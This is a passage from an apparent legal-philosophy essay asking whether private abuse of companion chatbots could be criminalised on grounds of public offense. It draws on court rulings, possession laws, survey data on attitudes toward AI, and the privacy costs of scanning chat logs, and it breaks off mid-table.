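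Even if a court could reliably identify the cruel users, the moralist would still have to show that their cruelty is serious enough to be a crime. The law doesn't punish a great deal of cruelty even when it has a victim. A man who tells his sister on her birthday that nobody has ever liked her has usually committed no crime, although she may remember it for the rest of her life. The moralist has to explain why the state should prosecute the Replika user, who hurt nobody, but not the brother.

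## How courts and legislatures have treated offense at private conduct

Courts have had to decide whether private conduct can be a crime because it appalls other people, mostly in cases about sex. Their rulings interpret constitutions and human rights treaties, so they can't settle whether the moralist is right about the Replika user. But they show what reasons governments give when defending such laws, and how much weight judges give to other people's feelings.

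### Dudgeon and the shocked public

On January 21, 1976, police with a drugs warrant searched the home of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man in Northern Ireland. They took letters and diaries in which he described homosexual acts, and questioned him about his sex life for about four and a half hours. Laws from 1861 and 1885 made such acts between men a crime there, even in private, although England and Wales had legalized them in 1967 for consenting men over 21. Prosecutors eventually decided not to charge him, and he got his papers back more than a year after the search, with other people's notes written over them.

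In *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to four that Northern Ireland's laws against sex between men violated Jeffrey Dudgeon's right to respect for his private life. The British government argued that the laws protected morals and that many people in Northern Ireland strongly opposed changing them. The judges accepted that many responsible people there sincerely believed a change would damage the moral fabric of society, but they treated this belief as relevant rather than sufficient to justify the laws. They acknowledged that people who think homosexuality immoral may be shocked or offended by what others do in private, but held that this "cannot on its own warrant the application of penal sanctions" when only consenting adults take part.

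That ruling directly addresses bare-knowledge offense, because the people whose feelings were at issue hadn't seen anything. It is less absolute than Mill's position, which gave such feelings no weight. The court weighed them and found that they weren't enough.

The court asked whether the laws were "necessary in a democratic society", which requires a pressing social need and a proportionate restriction. States normally have some freedom to judge what morality requires in their own country, but the court allowed less of it here and required particularly serious reasons because the laws reached "a most intimate aspect of private life". Northern Ireland had brought 62 prosecutions for homosexual offenses between 1972 and October 1980, mostly in cases involving minors, and the authorities had stopped enforcing the law against consenting men over 21. Nobody could show that moral standards had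 suffered or that the public had asked for stricter enforcement. In effect, the court tested Devlin's claim about social collapse against several years of experience and found nothing to support it.

Judge Zekia of Cyprus dissented. He argued that the majority in a religious country is also entitled to respect for its moral beliefs, and he predicted public turmoil if the law changed. That prediction is an argument about harm, but the people who objected to the conduct would be causing the harm. If their threats could justify a ban, any group could get one by threatening turmoil.

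The Replika user could rely on only part of this ruling. He too has a private life, and some people use companion chatbots as sexual partners, but a law against insulting software would not force him to choose between his sexuality and a criminal record, as Northern Ireland's law forced Dudgeon to. A court might therefore accept a less serious reason for such a law, but the government would still need a reason other than the public's shock.

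A later case shows how much reasons other than offense can matter. In 2012 the same court unanimously upheld Germany's conviction of Patrick Stübing, who had four children with his sister. Germany's constitutional court had cited a widely shared belief that incest should be a crime, but also the protection of families, the sister's dependence on him and the risk of genetic damage.

### Stanley's films and the public's sensibilities

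State and federal agents in Georgia searched Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found three reels of film in a desk drawer in an upstairs bedroom, watched them on his projector, and arrested him for possessing obscene material. The offense was a felony punishable by one to five years in prison unless the jury recommended otherwise.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), every U.S. Supreme Court justice voted to reverse Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films, three of them only because the agents who searched his home had no authority to seize the films. The other six held that the First Amendment forbids a state to punish the mere private possession of obscene material. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the state "has no business" telling a man alone at home which books he may read or which films he may watch.

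Georgia argued that if it could protect citizens' bodies, it could protect Stanley's mind too. Marshall answered that this came close to claiming a right to control what a person thinks. Georgia also argued that obscene films might lead to sexual violence. Marshall saw little evidence of this, and said a state could no more ban the films on that ground than ban chemistry books because someone might use them to make liquor.

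Marshall mentioned other people's feelings only to explain why the states could still regulate distribution. Material on public sale might reach children or "intrude upon the sensibilities or privacy of the general public", and films in a desk drawer did neither. He didn't discuss people who might be upset to learn of the films, because Georgia hadn't relied on their distress. But his reasoning gives that distress little weight, since he counted offense only where something intrudes on the person offended. Feinberg made much the same argument four years later about an obscene book that stays on its shelf.

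In a footnote, Marshall quoted the law professor Louis Henkin, who thought communities suppress obscenity mainly for their own purity and the good of the consumer, not to protect others. Henkin wrote, "Obscenity, at bottom, is not crime. Obscenity is sin." Feinberg later suspected something similar about laws against unwitnessed conduct.

The Supreme Court limited *Stanley* in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which let states punish people for keeping sexual images of real children at home. The court reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect the children in the images by destroying the market for such material, whereas Georgia had been trying to protect Stanley from himself. A liberal who follows Feinberg can accept both decisions, because only the Ohio case involved victims.

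### Lawrence and moral disapproval

Houston police answering a report of a weapons disturbance entered John Lawrence's apartment and found him having sex with another man, Tyron Garner. Texas made the act a crime only between people of the same sex. The men spent the night in custody, and a court later fined them $200 each.

In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Texas's sodomy law and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), which had upheld a similar law in Georgia. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, acknowledged that many people condemn homosexual conduct out of "profound and deep convictions", but wrote that the issue was whether a majority may use the criminal law to enforce those convictions on everyone. He adopted the principle from Justice Stevens's dissent in *Bowers* that a majority's traditional view of a practice as immoral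 is not sufficient reason to prohibit it. He also cited *Dudgeon* as evidence that other Western countries had reached the same conclusion.

Kennedy hardly mentions offense in his opinion in *Lawrence v. Texas*. He treated the Texas law as an expression of moral disapproval and asked whether that disapproval could justify it. The law also counts as moral disapproval under Feinberg's dilemma, since nobody was forced to watch the conduct it banned.

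A broad reading of *Lawrence* would prevent American legislatures from relying on legal moralism at all. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in dissent that laws against bigamy, adult incest, bestiality and obscenity could not survive the decision. Lower courts have mostly read it more narrowly. Wright's *Harm and Offense Today* collects recent decisions in which American judges still rely on morals. In one of them, a federal court upheld Chicago's ban on women baring their breasts in public and cited an interest in "promoting traditional moral norms and public order". A 2023 Oregon prosecution for abusing a corpse is closer to private chatbot abuse. Wright describes that case as based on public morals, without any harm the law would recognize or even offense to anyone who saw the act.

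He also points to a 2007 decision on an Illinois law that banned slaughtering horses for people to eat. A plant in the state that exported the meat to Europe challenged the law. Few people in Illinois would ever have seen the slaughter or the meat, but the court upheld the ban, partly because a state may want to prolong the lives of animals its people are fond of. The horses were living animals, though, and the law restricted a business, so the case is of little help in judging what someone does alone at home.

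Kennedy also stressed that *Lawrence* did not involve minors, coercion, public conduct or prostitution. The case concerned two adults whose relationship the state was treating as criminal. A man who degrades a chatbot has no partner whose dignity is at stake, and a judge could decide that the freedom to do so matters much less. Texas might then need only a modest reason for a ban, and American courts have not been consistent about whether moral disapproval qualifies as one.

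### Labaye and the move from tolerance to harm

Canadian judges used to decide whether conduct was indecent by asking what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians doing, not what they would be willing to do or watch themselves. This made offense at merely knowing about the conduct part of the definition of the crime.

Jean-Paul Labaye ran L'Orage, a club in Montreal where members met for group sex. They paid a fee and had an interview meant to screen out anyone who might be surprised. The sex took place on the third floor, behind a door marked "Privé" with a numeric lock. A trial court convicted Labaye of keeping a bawdy-house, which Canadian law defined partly as a place people use for acts of indecency.

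The Supreme Court of Canada's *Jean-Paul Labaye v. Her Majesty the Queen*, decided on December 21, 2005, overturned the conviction by seven votes to two and gave indecency a new definition. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin set out two requirements, both of which the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt:

1. The conduct causes harm, or a significant risk of harm, of a kind that threatens a value recognized in the constitution or similar fundamental laws.
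2. The harm is serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society.

McLachlin gave three examples of the first requirement. Conduct may interfere with other people's autonomy by confronting them with something they don't want to see, it may predispose people to antisocial behavior, or it may injure those who take part. She explained the first example in terms much like Feinberg's. Public indecency harms people because they lose some of their freedom when they have to change their movements to avoid it. Strong moral disapproval isn't enough, even if most of the community shares it.

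Nobody at L'Orage was there unwillingly, and the court found no evidence of the other two harms. The two dissenting judges objected that the majority had abandoned community standards and considered only harm. They thought a court could still find conduct indecent because it went beyond what Canadians tolerate.

Private chatbot abuse would be hard to call indecent under this test. It confronts no one, the chatbot by assumption can't be injured, and the evidence that the user will become more dangerous is thin. But "harm to the functioning of society" is a vague standard. *Reconstitutions of Harm*, a study of how judges have applied *Labaye*, suggests results may still reflect judges' tastes more than evidence. The ruling interpreted one word in a statute and didn't bar Parliament from passing a different law. Parliament moved in the other direction in 2019, when it repealed the bawdy-house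 offense.

### Crimes of possessing simulated material

A defender of the ban can find more support in legislation. Several countries punish people for material they keep at home even when nobody was hurt in making it.

In 2003 Graham Coutts strangled Jane Longhurst, a teacher in Brighton, England. He had often looked at websites showing violent sex, and her mother campaigned for a law against such material. The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 made it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess an "extreme pornographic image". The image must be realistic, explicit and "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". It must also show one of a short list of acts, including life-threatening violence and sex with an animal or a corpse. Parliament added rape to the list in 2015. The maximum penalty is two or three years in prison, depending on the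 image.

The government said it wanted to protect the people who appear in such images, reduce demand, and keep viewers from developing an interest in sexual violence. It also said that most people would find the material abhorrent. But it admitted in its 2005 consultation that research supported no definite conclusion about the material's long-term effects on viewers.

The law also covers staged scenes with consenting actors if they look real. Protecting performers is a good reason to ban images of real violence, but it doesn't explain this wider reach. A participant may have a defense if nobody was harmed without consent, but someone who only downloads the same image does not. To justify covering staged images, the government had to rely on abhorrence and on uncertain effects on viewers.

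The Act exempts films that Britain's film classification board has approved, although a violent feature film might influence some viewers just as much as the banned images. A Parliament concerned only with influence would have had little reason to single out images that are both disgusting and pornographic. Abhorrence therefore seems to have helped decide which risky material became illegal, even though the government never offered it as a sufficient reason.

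One early prosecution showed how difficult such a law can be to apply. In 2009 prosecutors in Wales charged Andrew Holland over a clip that seemed to show a woman having sex with a tiger. They dropped that charge after listening to the soundtrack, in which the tiger, a man in a costume, jokes about a breakfast cereal. A court reading a transcript of chatbot abuse would have similar trouble recognizing jokes, often without any audio.

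The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 went further by banning the possession of "prohibited images of children" that are not photographs, such as drawings and cartoons. The images must be pornographic, meet the same standard of offensiveness and show certain sexual content, but no real child has to be involved. The maximum penalty is again three years in prison. When the government proposed the offense in 2007, it said it knew of no specific research linking such images to crimes against children. It relied on the view of police and child welfare groups that the images reinforce harmful attitudes, and on a concern that abusers could use them to groom children.

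Laws against childlike sex dolls rely on similar arguments. Australia made possession a crime in 2019, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, because legislators feared that users would go on to abuse children. Germany followed in 2021, with a maximum of three years for possession, on the ground that using a doll could lower a person's inhibitions. Critics replied that there was little evidence either way. Britain first used an 1876 customs law that bans importing indecent or obscene articles, and in 2017 a judge ruled that a childlike doll was obscene under it. The customs ban comes closest to resting on abhorrence, because prosecutors don't have to show that an article is likely to harm anyone, but it covers only importing the doll, not what the owner does with it.

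| Law | Private conduct it punishes | Harm that legislators cited | Place of abhorrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2008 | Possessing extreme pornography | Injury to performers, demand for more, effects on viewers | In the definition and among the government's reasons |
| Britain, 2009 | Possessing prohibited images of children | Attitudes toward children, grooming | In the definition |
| Australia, 2019 | Possessing a childlike sex doll | Later abuse of children | Not in the definition |
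| Germany, 2021 | Possessing a childlike sex doll | Lower inhibitions against abuse | Not in the definition |

The market argument from *Osborne* applies only weakly to drawings and dolls, because making them normally requires no child. Legislators therefore relied mainly on the harm the owner might do later. They acted on weak evidence of that harm, probably because it was so serious and because hardly anyone would defend the conduct. Feinberg's rule that a more serious harm can justify a ban at a lower probability explains some of this. Abhorrence probably explains much of the rest, since it made legislators less inclined to demand proof.

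None of these laws openly relies on abhorrence alone. The legislators who passed them evidently thought they had to name a possible victim, even for material that almost everyone finds repulsive. People agree much less about chatbot abuse, and a legislator who followed the same pattern to ban all of it would first have to say whom it endangers.

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ban on possessing child pornography, which in Canada can include written stories and drawings of imaginary children. The judges thought Parliament had a reasonable basis for expecting harm. But they made an exception for stories and drawings that a person creates alone, from imagination, and keeps strictly for private use, because they didn't think a possible danger to children was enough to justify banning these. They reasoned that punishing someone for such works would come very close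 to punishing thoughts and would do little to protect children.

### Anderegg's images

AI has made this kind of material much easier to produce. In October 2023, Meta reported a user who seemed to have sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors say he made the images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. They accept that the images in the charges show no real child. His devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them depicting child sexual abuse, according to a court filing reported by The Independent.

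A grand jury charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to someone under 16. The U.S. Department of Justice put the maximum penalty for all four counts at 70 years in prison. Anderegg argued that *Stanley* gave him a right to make and keep such images in his home. The trial judge agreed that he had a right to keep them there and dismissed the possession charge, but left the other three in place. The government appealed.

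On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. The three judges ruled only on Anderegg's case and did not strike down the statute as a whole. They said they had "some concerns" about where the Supreme Court had drawn its lines, now that software can produce images almost indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse, but only the Supreme Court could redraw those lines.

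The main obstacle for the government, apart from *Stanley*, was *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that covered images whether or not they were obscene. It distinguished *Osborne* because no child had taken part in making the images. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) summarizes the four arguments that the government made again in the new case:

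- Abusers could use the images to groom children.
- The images could normalize sexual abuse.
- A ban would reduce demand for images of real children.
- Without a ban, investigators would struggle to tell real images from artificial ones.

All four are about harm. Few kinds of material appall more people, but the government didn't argue that this revulsion was itself a reason to punish Anderegg for what he kept on his laptop. Offense did play a part earlier, in determining whether the material was obscene. American law treats material as obscene only if, among other things, it shows sexual conduct in a "patently offensive" way and appeals to a prurient interest by the community's standards. The public's reaction therefore helps determine what a person may sell or send to others, but under *Stanley* it doesn't determine what he may keep at home.

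Anderegg still faces the production charge after the decision, even though he allegedly made the images in private on his own computer. Someone who asks an AI system for obscene images both produces and possesses them, so a right to possess them may not protect him much if the state can punish him for producing them.

The case may continue. One judge wrote separately that lower courts would benefit from more Supreme Court guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes the ruling as a potential constitutional test for Texas, which in 2025 made it a crime to possess obscene images that appear to show a child, including cartoons and AI-generated pictures. Texas belongs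 to a different federal circuit, so its courts don't have to follow *Anderegg*.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) ask the Supreme Court to rule on the same federal statute on behalf of another man, who was convicted over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer that shows no real or real-looking person. He was convicted under the statute's provision on possession with intent to distribute, so his case differs from Stanley's, but he too asks whether the state may punish someone for a picture made without involving a real child.

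### Existing law and the private chat

In the United States, a law against insulting a chatbot would also have to overcome the constitution's protection of speech. Most insults don't fall under the exception for obscenity, which covers only sexual material. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. The government had proposed weighing the value of a category of speech against its harm to society, much as Feinberg weighs the reasonableness of conduct against the offense it causes. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "startling and dangerous" as a general test of which speech the constitution protects. A year later, the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Alito had described some of the games in gruesome detail, and Justice Scalia replied for the majority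 that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression".

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage of a lawsuit that Character.AI's did. The user's own words are an easier case because he chooses them and they express something, however ugly. Treating his typing as conduct because he isn't communicating with anyone, as a defender of the ban might, would also leave diaries unprotected, and few American judges would accept that.

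Canadian law may already cover some role-play. Because its ban on child pornography includes written material, a user who acts out the sexual abuse of a child with a chatbot could possess an illegal text. The exception in *Sharpe* might not protect him, because the model wrote part of the text and the company may keep a copy on its servers. But the judges created the exception to protect private imagination, and a user could argue that using a chatbot is much like writing in a notebook.

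The law that comes closest to covering ordinary chatbot abuse is probably section 127 of Britain's Communications Act 2003, which makes it a crime, with a maximum of six months in prison, to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public electronic communications network. In 2006 the House of Lords applied it to Leslie Collins, who had used racist language in a series of calls to his member of Parliament's offices. The judges held that the crime is complete when the person sends the message, whether or not anyone receives it or takes offense. Lord Bingham explained that Parliament aimed to stop the use of a public network for messages that violate society's basic standards, not to protect people from unwelcome messages.

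A message to a companion chatbot usually travels over the same network, and on Bingham's account it wouldn't matter that nobody reads it. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that Parliament meant "sending a message" to include typing to software. The judges in Collins's case also looked at whether the words would grossly offend the people they relate to. An insult like "stupid" aimed at an invented girlfriend relates to no real person, though racist or sexist slurs might relate to real people who never see them. British courts must interpret the offense in a way that respects free expression and private life. *Dudgeon* would count against punishing someone merely because others would be shocked to learn what he had typed.

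Recent legislation on companion chatbots mostly regulates companies. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators to respond to signs that a user may be suicidal and to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for minors, including measures against sexually explicit content. It also lets injured users sue. The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from companion chatbots and punish companies whose chatbots draw minors into sexual conversations. All three are meant to protect users, and none makes it a crime for an adult to insult a chatbot.

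Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho's statute denies personhood to animals in the same sentence, yet the state still punishes cruelty to animals. Its legislature could likewise protect chatbots without making them persons if it came to believe that they suffer.

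## What a ban on unseen abuse would have to show

Legislators have rarely punished private conduct without naming someone it might harm. A defender of the ban may think they were too cautious. But even if the distress of people who merely know about chatbot abuse has some weight, she would still have to show that it outweighs what a ban would take from users. Feinberg's balancing test is the obvious way to check.

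Some factors are quick to settle. Locality counts against the ban, as does the fact that the user has nowhere less offensive to do this. Motive also counts against it, because the user isn't trying to upset the people who object. Avoidability gives the ban more support, since people can't escape what they know by closing the page. The case for a ban then depends mainly on how serious the offense is and how much the conduct is worth.

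### How many people disapprove

The Sentience Institute, a research organization, has surveyed Americans about the moral treatment of AI since 2021 in its AIMS series. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a supplement to that series, asked 1,099 adults how far they agreed with statements such as "Torturing robots/AIs is wrong". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60.7 percent of those with an opinion agreed, and that agreement was 15.7 points higher when the statement was about sentient AIs.

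The word "torturing" suggests a victim in pain, and some respondents may have believed there was one. The newest wave of the series dates from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17 percent of a nationally representative sample believed sentient robots or AIs already existed, and another 38 percent weren't sure. People who object because they think the chatbot suffers are objecting to harm. To find out how many would object anyway, researchers would have to ask about a chatbot that feels nothing.

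Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied something closer to ordinary chatbot abuse. They asked 589 American adults to rate the acceptability of various actions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Being "consistently rude and insulting" to a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa received an average rating of 2.82, clearly on the unacceptable side. Each person rated only 12 of the study's 100 items, so that average comes from roughly 70 people.

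Deleting an AI companion that says it has developed feelings and asks not to be "killed" scored 4.75, on the acceptable side. If respondents had cared mainly about the AI's welfare, they would probably have judged the deletion more harshly than the insults. They seem instead to have judged the user's manners or character, which people can do without believing that anyone suffers. This is better evidence for the ban's defender than the question about torture.

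The figure of 2.82 may understate how harshly people would judge the Replika user, because daily rudeness to Siri is much milder than hours of degradation. Eriksson and colleagues also recruited their sample through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. When Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis compared 1,510 Prolific users with their representative sample of 1,099, the Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI.

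Still, a sizable minority sees nothing wrong. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports a June 2024 poll of 2,000 Americans in which 27 percent agreed that it is fine to be rude or shout at things like Alexa because "they have no feelings". Men agreed more often than women, by 34 percent to 20. Respondents had signed up for online surveys or received an incentive, so the exact numbers may be off. Even so, offense at chatbot abuse falls well short of the near-universal offense that Feinberg required in 1973. His later test has no such threshold, though the number of people offended still matters.

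### Disapproval, distress and punishment

The offense principle is about disliked mental states, but all the figures so far measure disapproval. A person can rate an action 2 out of 7 and soon forget about it. A ban would pass the test only if people felt bad enough about the abuse, for long enough, that their feelings outweighed someone's liberty.

Researchers have mostly measured the feelings of people who see the abuse. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating one of three robots, ranging from a spider-like machine to a humanoid, and then measured the viewers' anger. Whether people extended moral concern to a robot depended on how human it looked. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) also counts verbal harassment as robot abuse, and cites earlier work that found more empathy for robots with more human features.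 A chatbot has no body, though its writing may be much more humanlike than those robots' behavior.

Neither result shows how people feel when they know about the abuse but haven't seen it. In the newest AIMS wave, 4 percent of the representative sample had directly witnessed someone abusing a robot and 13 percent had seen it in a GIF or other visual media. For nearly everyone else, any distress would have to come from hearing or reading about it. The backlash against the "AI torture chamber" shows that some people become very upset this way, but the people who post about a scandal are the ones who mind most.

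Support for punishment doesn't automatically follow from moral disapproval. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their judgments of how wrong the acts were moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and had moved further two weeks later. Their views on punishment didn't change. The scenarios weren't about chatbot abuse, but the result suggests that people can come to think worse of an act without wanting the state to do more about it.

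A similar gap appears in opinions about AI. Although most people with an opinion told the AIMS researchers that torturing AIs is wrong, only 26.8 percent supported legal rights and 29.3 percent would consider taking part in a demonstration. The comparison is rough, because the law can protect something without giving it rights, as animal cruelty laws do. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI systems that respondents were confident could have experiences. More people agreed than disagreed that the law should protect such systems, but support for protecting their welfare was much lower than for protecting animals and closer to that for protecting businesses. If people are lukewarm about protecting an AI that can feel, they are unlikely to be eager to prosecute someone for insulting a chatbot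 that has no feelings.

A better study would tell a random half of its participants about a man who degrades a chatbot in private and make clear that the chatbot feels nothing. It would measure everyone's mood that evening and again a month later, and ask what penalty, if any, the man should get. It would also ask about private conduct that people deplore but wouldn't criminalize, such as mocking a dead friend in a diary. If the distress were gone by the next morning, defenders of the ban would have to rely on adding up tiny amounts of distress across a large public, and that reasoning can justify banning almost anything.

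### What the abuse is worth to the user

Fritts raises the possibility that a chatbot could serve as a punching bag and spare a human partner. She also worries that people who would never otherwise be cruel may try cruelty on something they believe they can't hurt.

Hitting a real punching bag doesn't seem to reduce anger. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Activities that get people worked up, such as hitting a bag or jogging, made almost no difference on average (0.02). According to VCU Magazine, punching or kicking an object neither reduced anger nor increased it. These findings weaken a user's claim that he needs to abuse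 a chatbot to calm down, but they don't support a critic's claim that the abuse makes the user angrier.

Typing insults differs from hitting a bag, and the evidence on putting anger into words is more mixed. *Understanding #vent Channels on Discord* (2024) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nils and Rimé, in which people who talked about an upsetting video were more likely to keep feeling bad about it. They recovered better if the listener helped them think about it differently. But *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a study of young adults in which venting with an AI's help reduced negative feelings more than the alternative, at least for people who were fairly worked up.

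But a user can complain to a chatbot about a horrible boss, and get whatever benefit there is from venting, without abusing the chatbot. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), a small feasibility study, people reported less stress after a chatbot helped them look at a stressful situation in a new way. A companion that only apologizes when its user calls it worthless probably helps him much less.

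So the therapeutic case for the abuse is weak. The public seems to agree, since only 8 percent of the people Eriksson and colleagues asked thought insulting a voice assistant benefited anyone. The Replika user could say that he simply enjoys it. Enjoyment counts for something in Feinberg's test, but not for much when it comes from a nasty pastime that a man could give up without changing his life.

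Other people type similar words for much better reasons. A novelist may be trying to write a convincing bully. A company that sells a chatbot to teenagers should know how the chatbot responds when one of them threatens it. The experiments by Guey and colleagues and by Bernays and colleagues both required sending chatbots hostile messages. A ban without exceptions would have made those experiments a crime, even though supporters of a ban need some of the evidence they produced.

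A legislature could exempt fiction, testing and research, as Anthropic does in its terms. Anthropic can keep its exemption loose because a user it misjudges usually loses only a conversation. A criminal court would have to decide whether an unpublished writer was working on a novel or only says so now, and its answer would determine whether the writer is convicted.

### Looking into the locked room

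The abuse has so little value that weighing it only against the offense might favor a ban, if the distress proved real and lasting. But enforcing a ban also means finding the people who break it. In 1973 Feinberg called the burden of looking into everyone's locked rooms "exorbitant", counting lost privacy, anxiety, hypocrisy and a loss of spontaneity.

He also thought that a state unwilling to accept that consequence would enforce the law only occasionally and at random. Some people would be taken to court for what thousands of others did freely, and anyone who knew a person's secret could use it for blackmail or revenge. For example, a woman who finds her former husband's chatbot conversations on an old tablet could threaten to send them to the police unless he gives up the house.

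Chat logs are much easier to search than a locked room was in 1973. A company already stores the conversations, so the state could require it to scan them all, have employees review whatever the software flags, and report confirmed cases to the police. But the search would cover everyone who uses the service. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) finds that about half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily.

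These invented figures illustrate what scanning on this scale would involve. Suppose people have 10 million private conversations with chatbots a day, and one in 1,000 contains abuse that the law forbids. The scanning software catches 90 percent of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Human reviewers then confirm every flagged case of real abuse and throw out 95 percent of the false flags.

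| Stage, per day | Conversations with illegal abuse | Other conversations | Share that is really abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company scans | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| The software flags | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| The reviewers report to the police | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |

About 11 of every 12 flags are mistakes, even though the software wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent conversations, because innocent conversations far outnumber abusive ones. If it wrongly flagged only a tenth as many, more than half of its flags would still be mistakes. At five minutes per flag, the review in the table would take about 9,000 hours a day, which would require more than 1,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

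The police would receive about 5.1 million reports a year, 1.8 million of them about people who had done nothing illegal. They would include novelists, testers, people quoting someone else's insults, and friends who passed a phone around and dared each other to be rude to the chatbot. The woman who used a chatbot to confront her abusive father would be especially hard to clear, because she would have to tell a stranger about her childhood to explain herself.

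Real detectors may be better or worse than the software in this example. The general moderation labels in Zeng and colleagues' data were about as unreliable at spotting abuse of the assistant. A detector built specifically for chatbot abuse would probably be better at recognizing when the assistant is the target, but it would still do poorly at identifying motive, which often isn't in the text.

Scanning would also expose more people to chatbot abuse, even though the ban is meant to spare people the thought of it. In the example, more than a thousand paid reviewers read 9,000 abusive conversations a day that no one would otherwise have seen, along with nearly 100,000 private conversations that weren't abusive.

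The most determined users could still evade a ban. The "torture chamber" used small open models, which people can run on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. To reach those users, the state would have to search their computers, which would be almost literally looking into the locked rooms Feinberg had in mind. Otherwise, the ban would fall mainly on people who had used an ordinary app and didn't know how to avoid detection.

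Law enforcement already accepts some of these drawbacks when the crime is serious enough. Many people think companies are right to scan for images of real child abuse, even though the software makes mistakes, because there are children to rescue. With chatbot abuse there is nobody to rescue, so the public's offense alone would have to justify the scanning.

### Whether a ban would breed more offense

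The ban might not even leave that public less offended. Simpson accepts Feinberg's premise that offense can limit people's freedom, but still objects that regulating it encourages more of it. This Backfiring Problem, as he calls it, depends on three claims:

1. Whether a passing dislike turns into lasting offense depends on what people take the conduct to mean.
2. Social norms guide people when they decide what it means.
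3. The law helps to shape those norms.

Simpson illustrates the last claim with smoking, which strict regulation helped turn from something appealing or neutral into something seedy. People likewise take a law against offensive conduct as a sign that their feelings deserve special concern, so they are more likely to dwell on those feelings, without necessarily exaggerating or faking them.

Simpson doubts that laws against noise make people more annoyed by noise, as the same reasoning might suggest. A foul smell or a piercing sound bothers people in much the same way everywhere, while the things that offend them differ widely between cultures. If that explains why noise and offense differ in this way, a ban based on bare-knowledge offense should be especially likely to increase the offense. The law can do little about the immediate reaction of someone who sees a naked stranger. But someone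 who reads that a man in another city insults his chatbot has no sight or sound to react to, so her reaction depends almost entirely on what she thinks the act means.

Simpson admits that a law might deter more offense than it creates. This is easy to imagine for an act that people can see, because fewer flashers mean fewer shocked passersby. It is harder to imagine for an act that nobody sees, because people are upset by what they believe goes on. The ban would help them only if they came to believe that the abuse had become rarer.

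Prosecutions could easily persuade the public that the abuse is continuing. To convict the Replika user, a prosecutor would have to show a court what he typed. Reporters would print the worst lines, and thousands of people would learn about conversations that had previously upset no one. Every later trial would remind them that other users are still doing it. If the only aim were to reduce public distress, it might be better to leave the subject alone and hope that newspapers lose interest.

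A defender of the ban could answer that a conviction also comforts people by showing that their society takes cruelty seriously. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger. The experiment with 53 participants shows that moral judgments can shift after a short conversation and stay shifted for two weeks, so a new crime and the publicity around it could plausibly change how people feel about an act they had hardly thought about before.

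A defender of the ban could also welcome the extra outrage. Simpson concedes that laws against sexual harassment may make victims feel more aggrieved, and that this is good because harassment is a serious wrong. If degrading a chatbot is wrong too, perhaps more people should be angry about it. Simpson replies that this argument works only where people broadly agree that the conduct is wrong, and that the fiercest conflicts over offense arise where they don't. Also, a defender who started from the offense principle wanted the ban to spare people distress. If she is now content for it to cause more distress, as long as the distress is justified, her real reason for the ban is that the conduct is wrong.

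### What milder measures could do

Because the offense principle allows only necessary prohibitions, a criminal ban also has to do better than the alternatives, which include doing nothing.

| Measure | What it could do for offended people | What it would cost users | Who would read private chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban with scanning | Might deter many users of ordinary apps, but would publicize the abuse | Prosecution for some, loss of privacy for all | Reviewers, police and courts |
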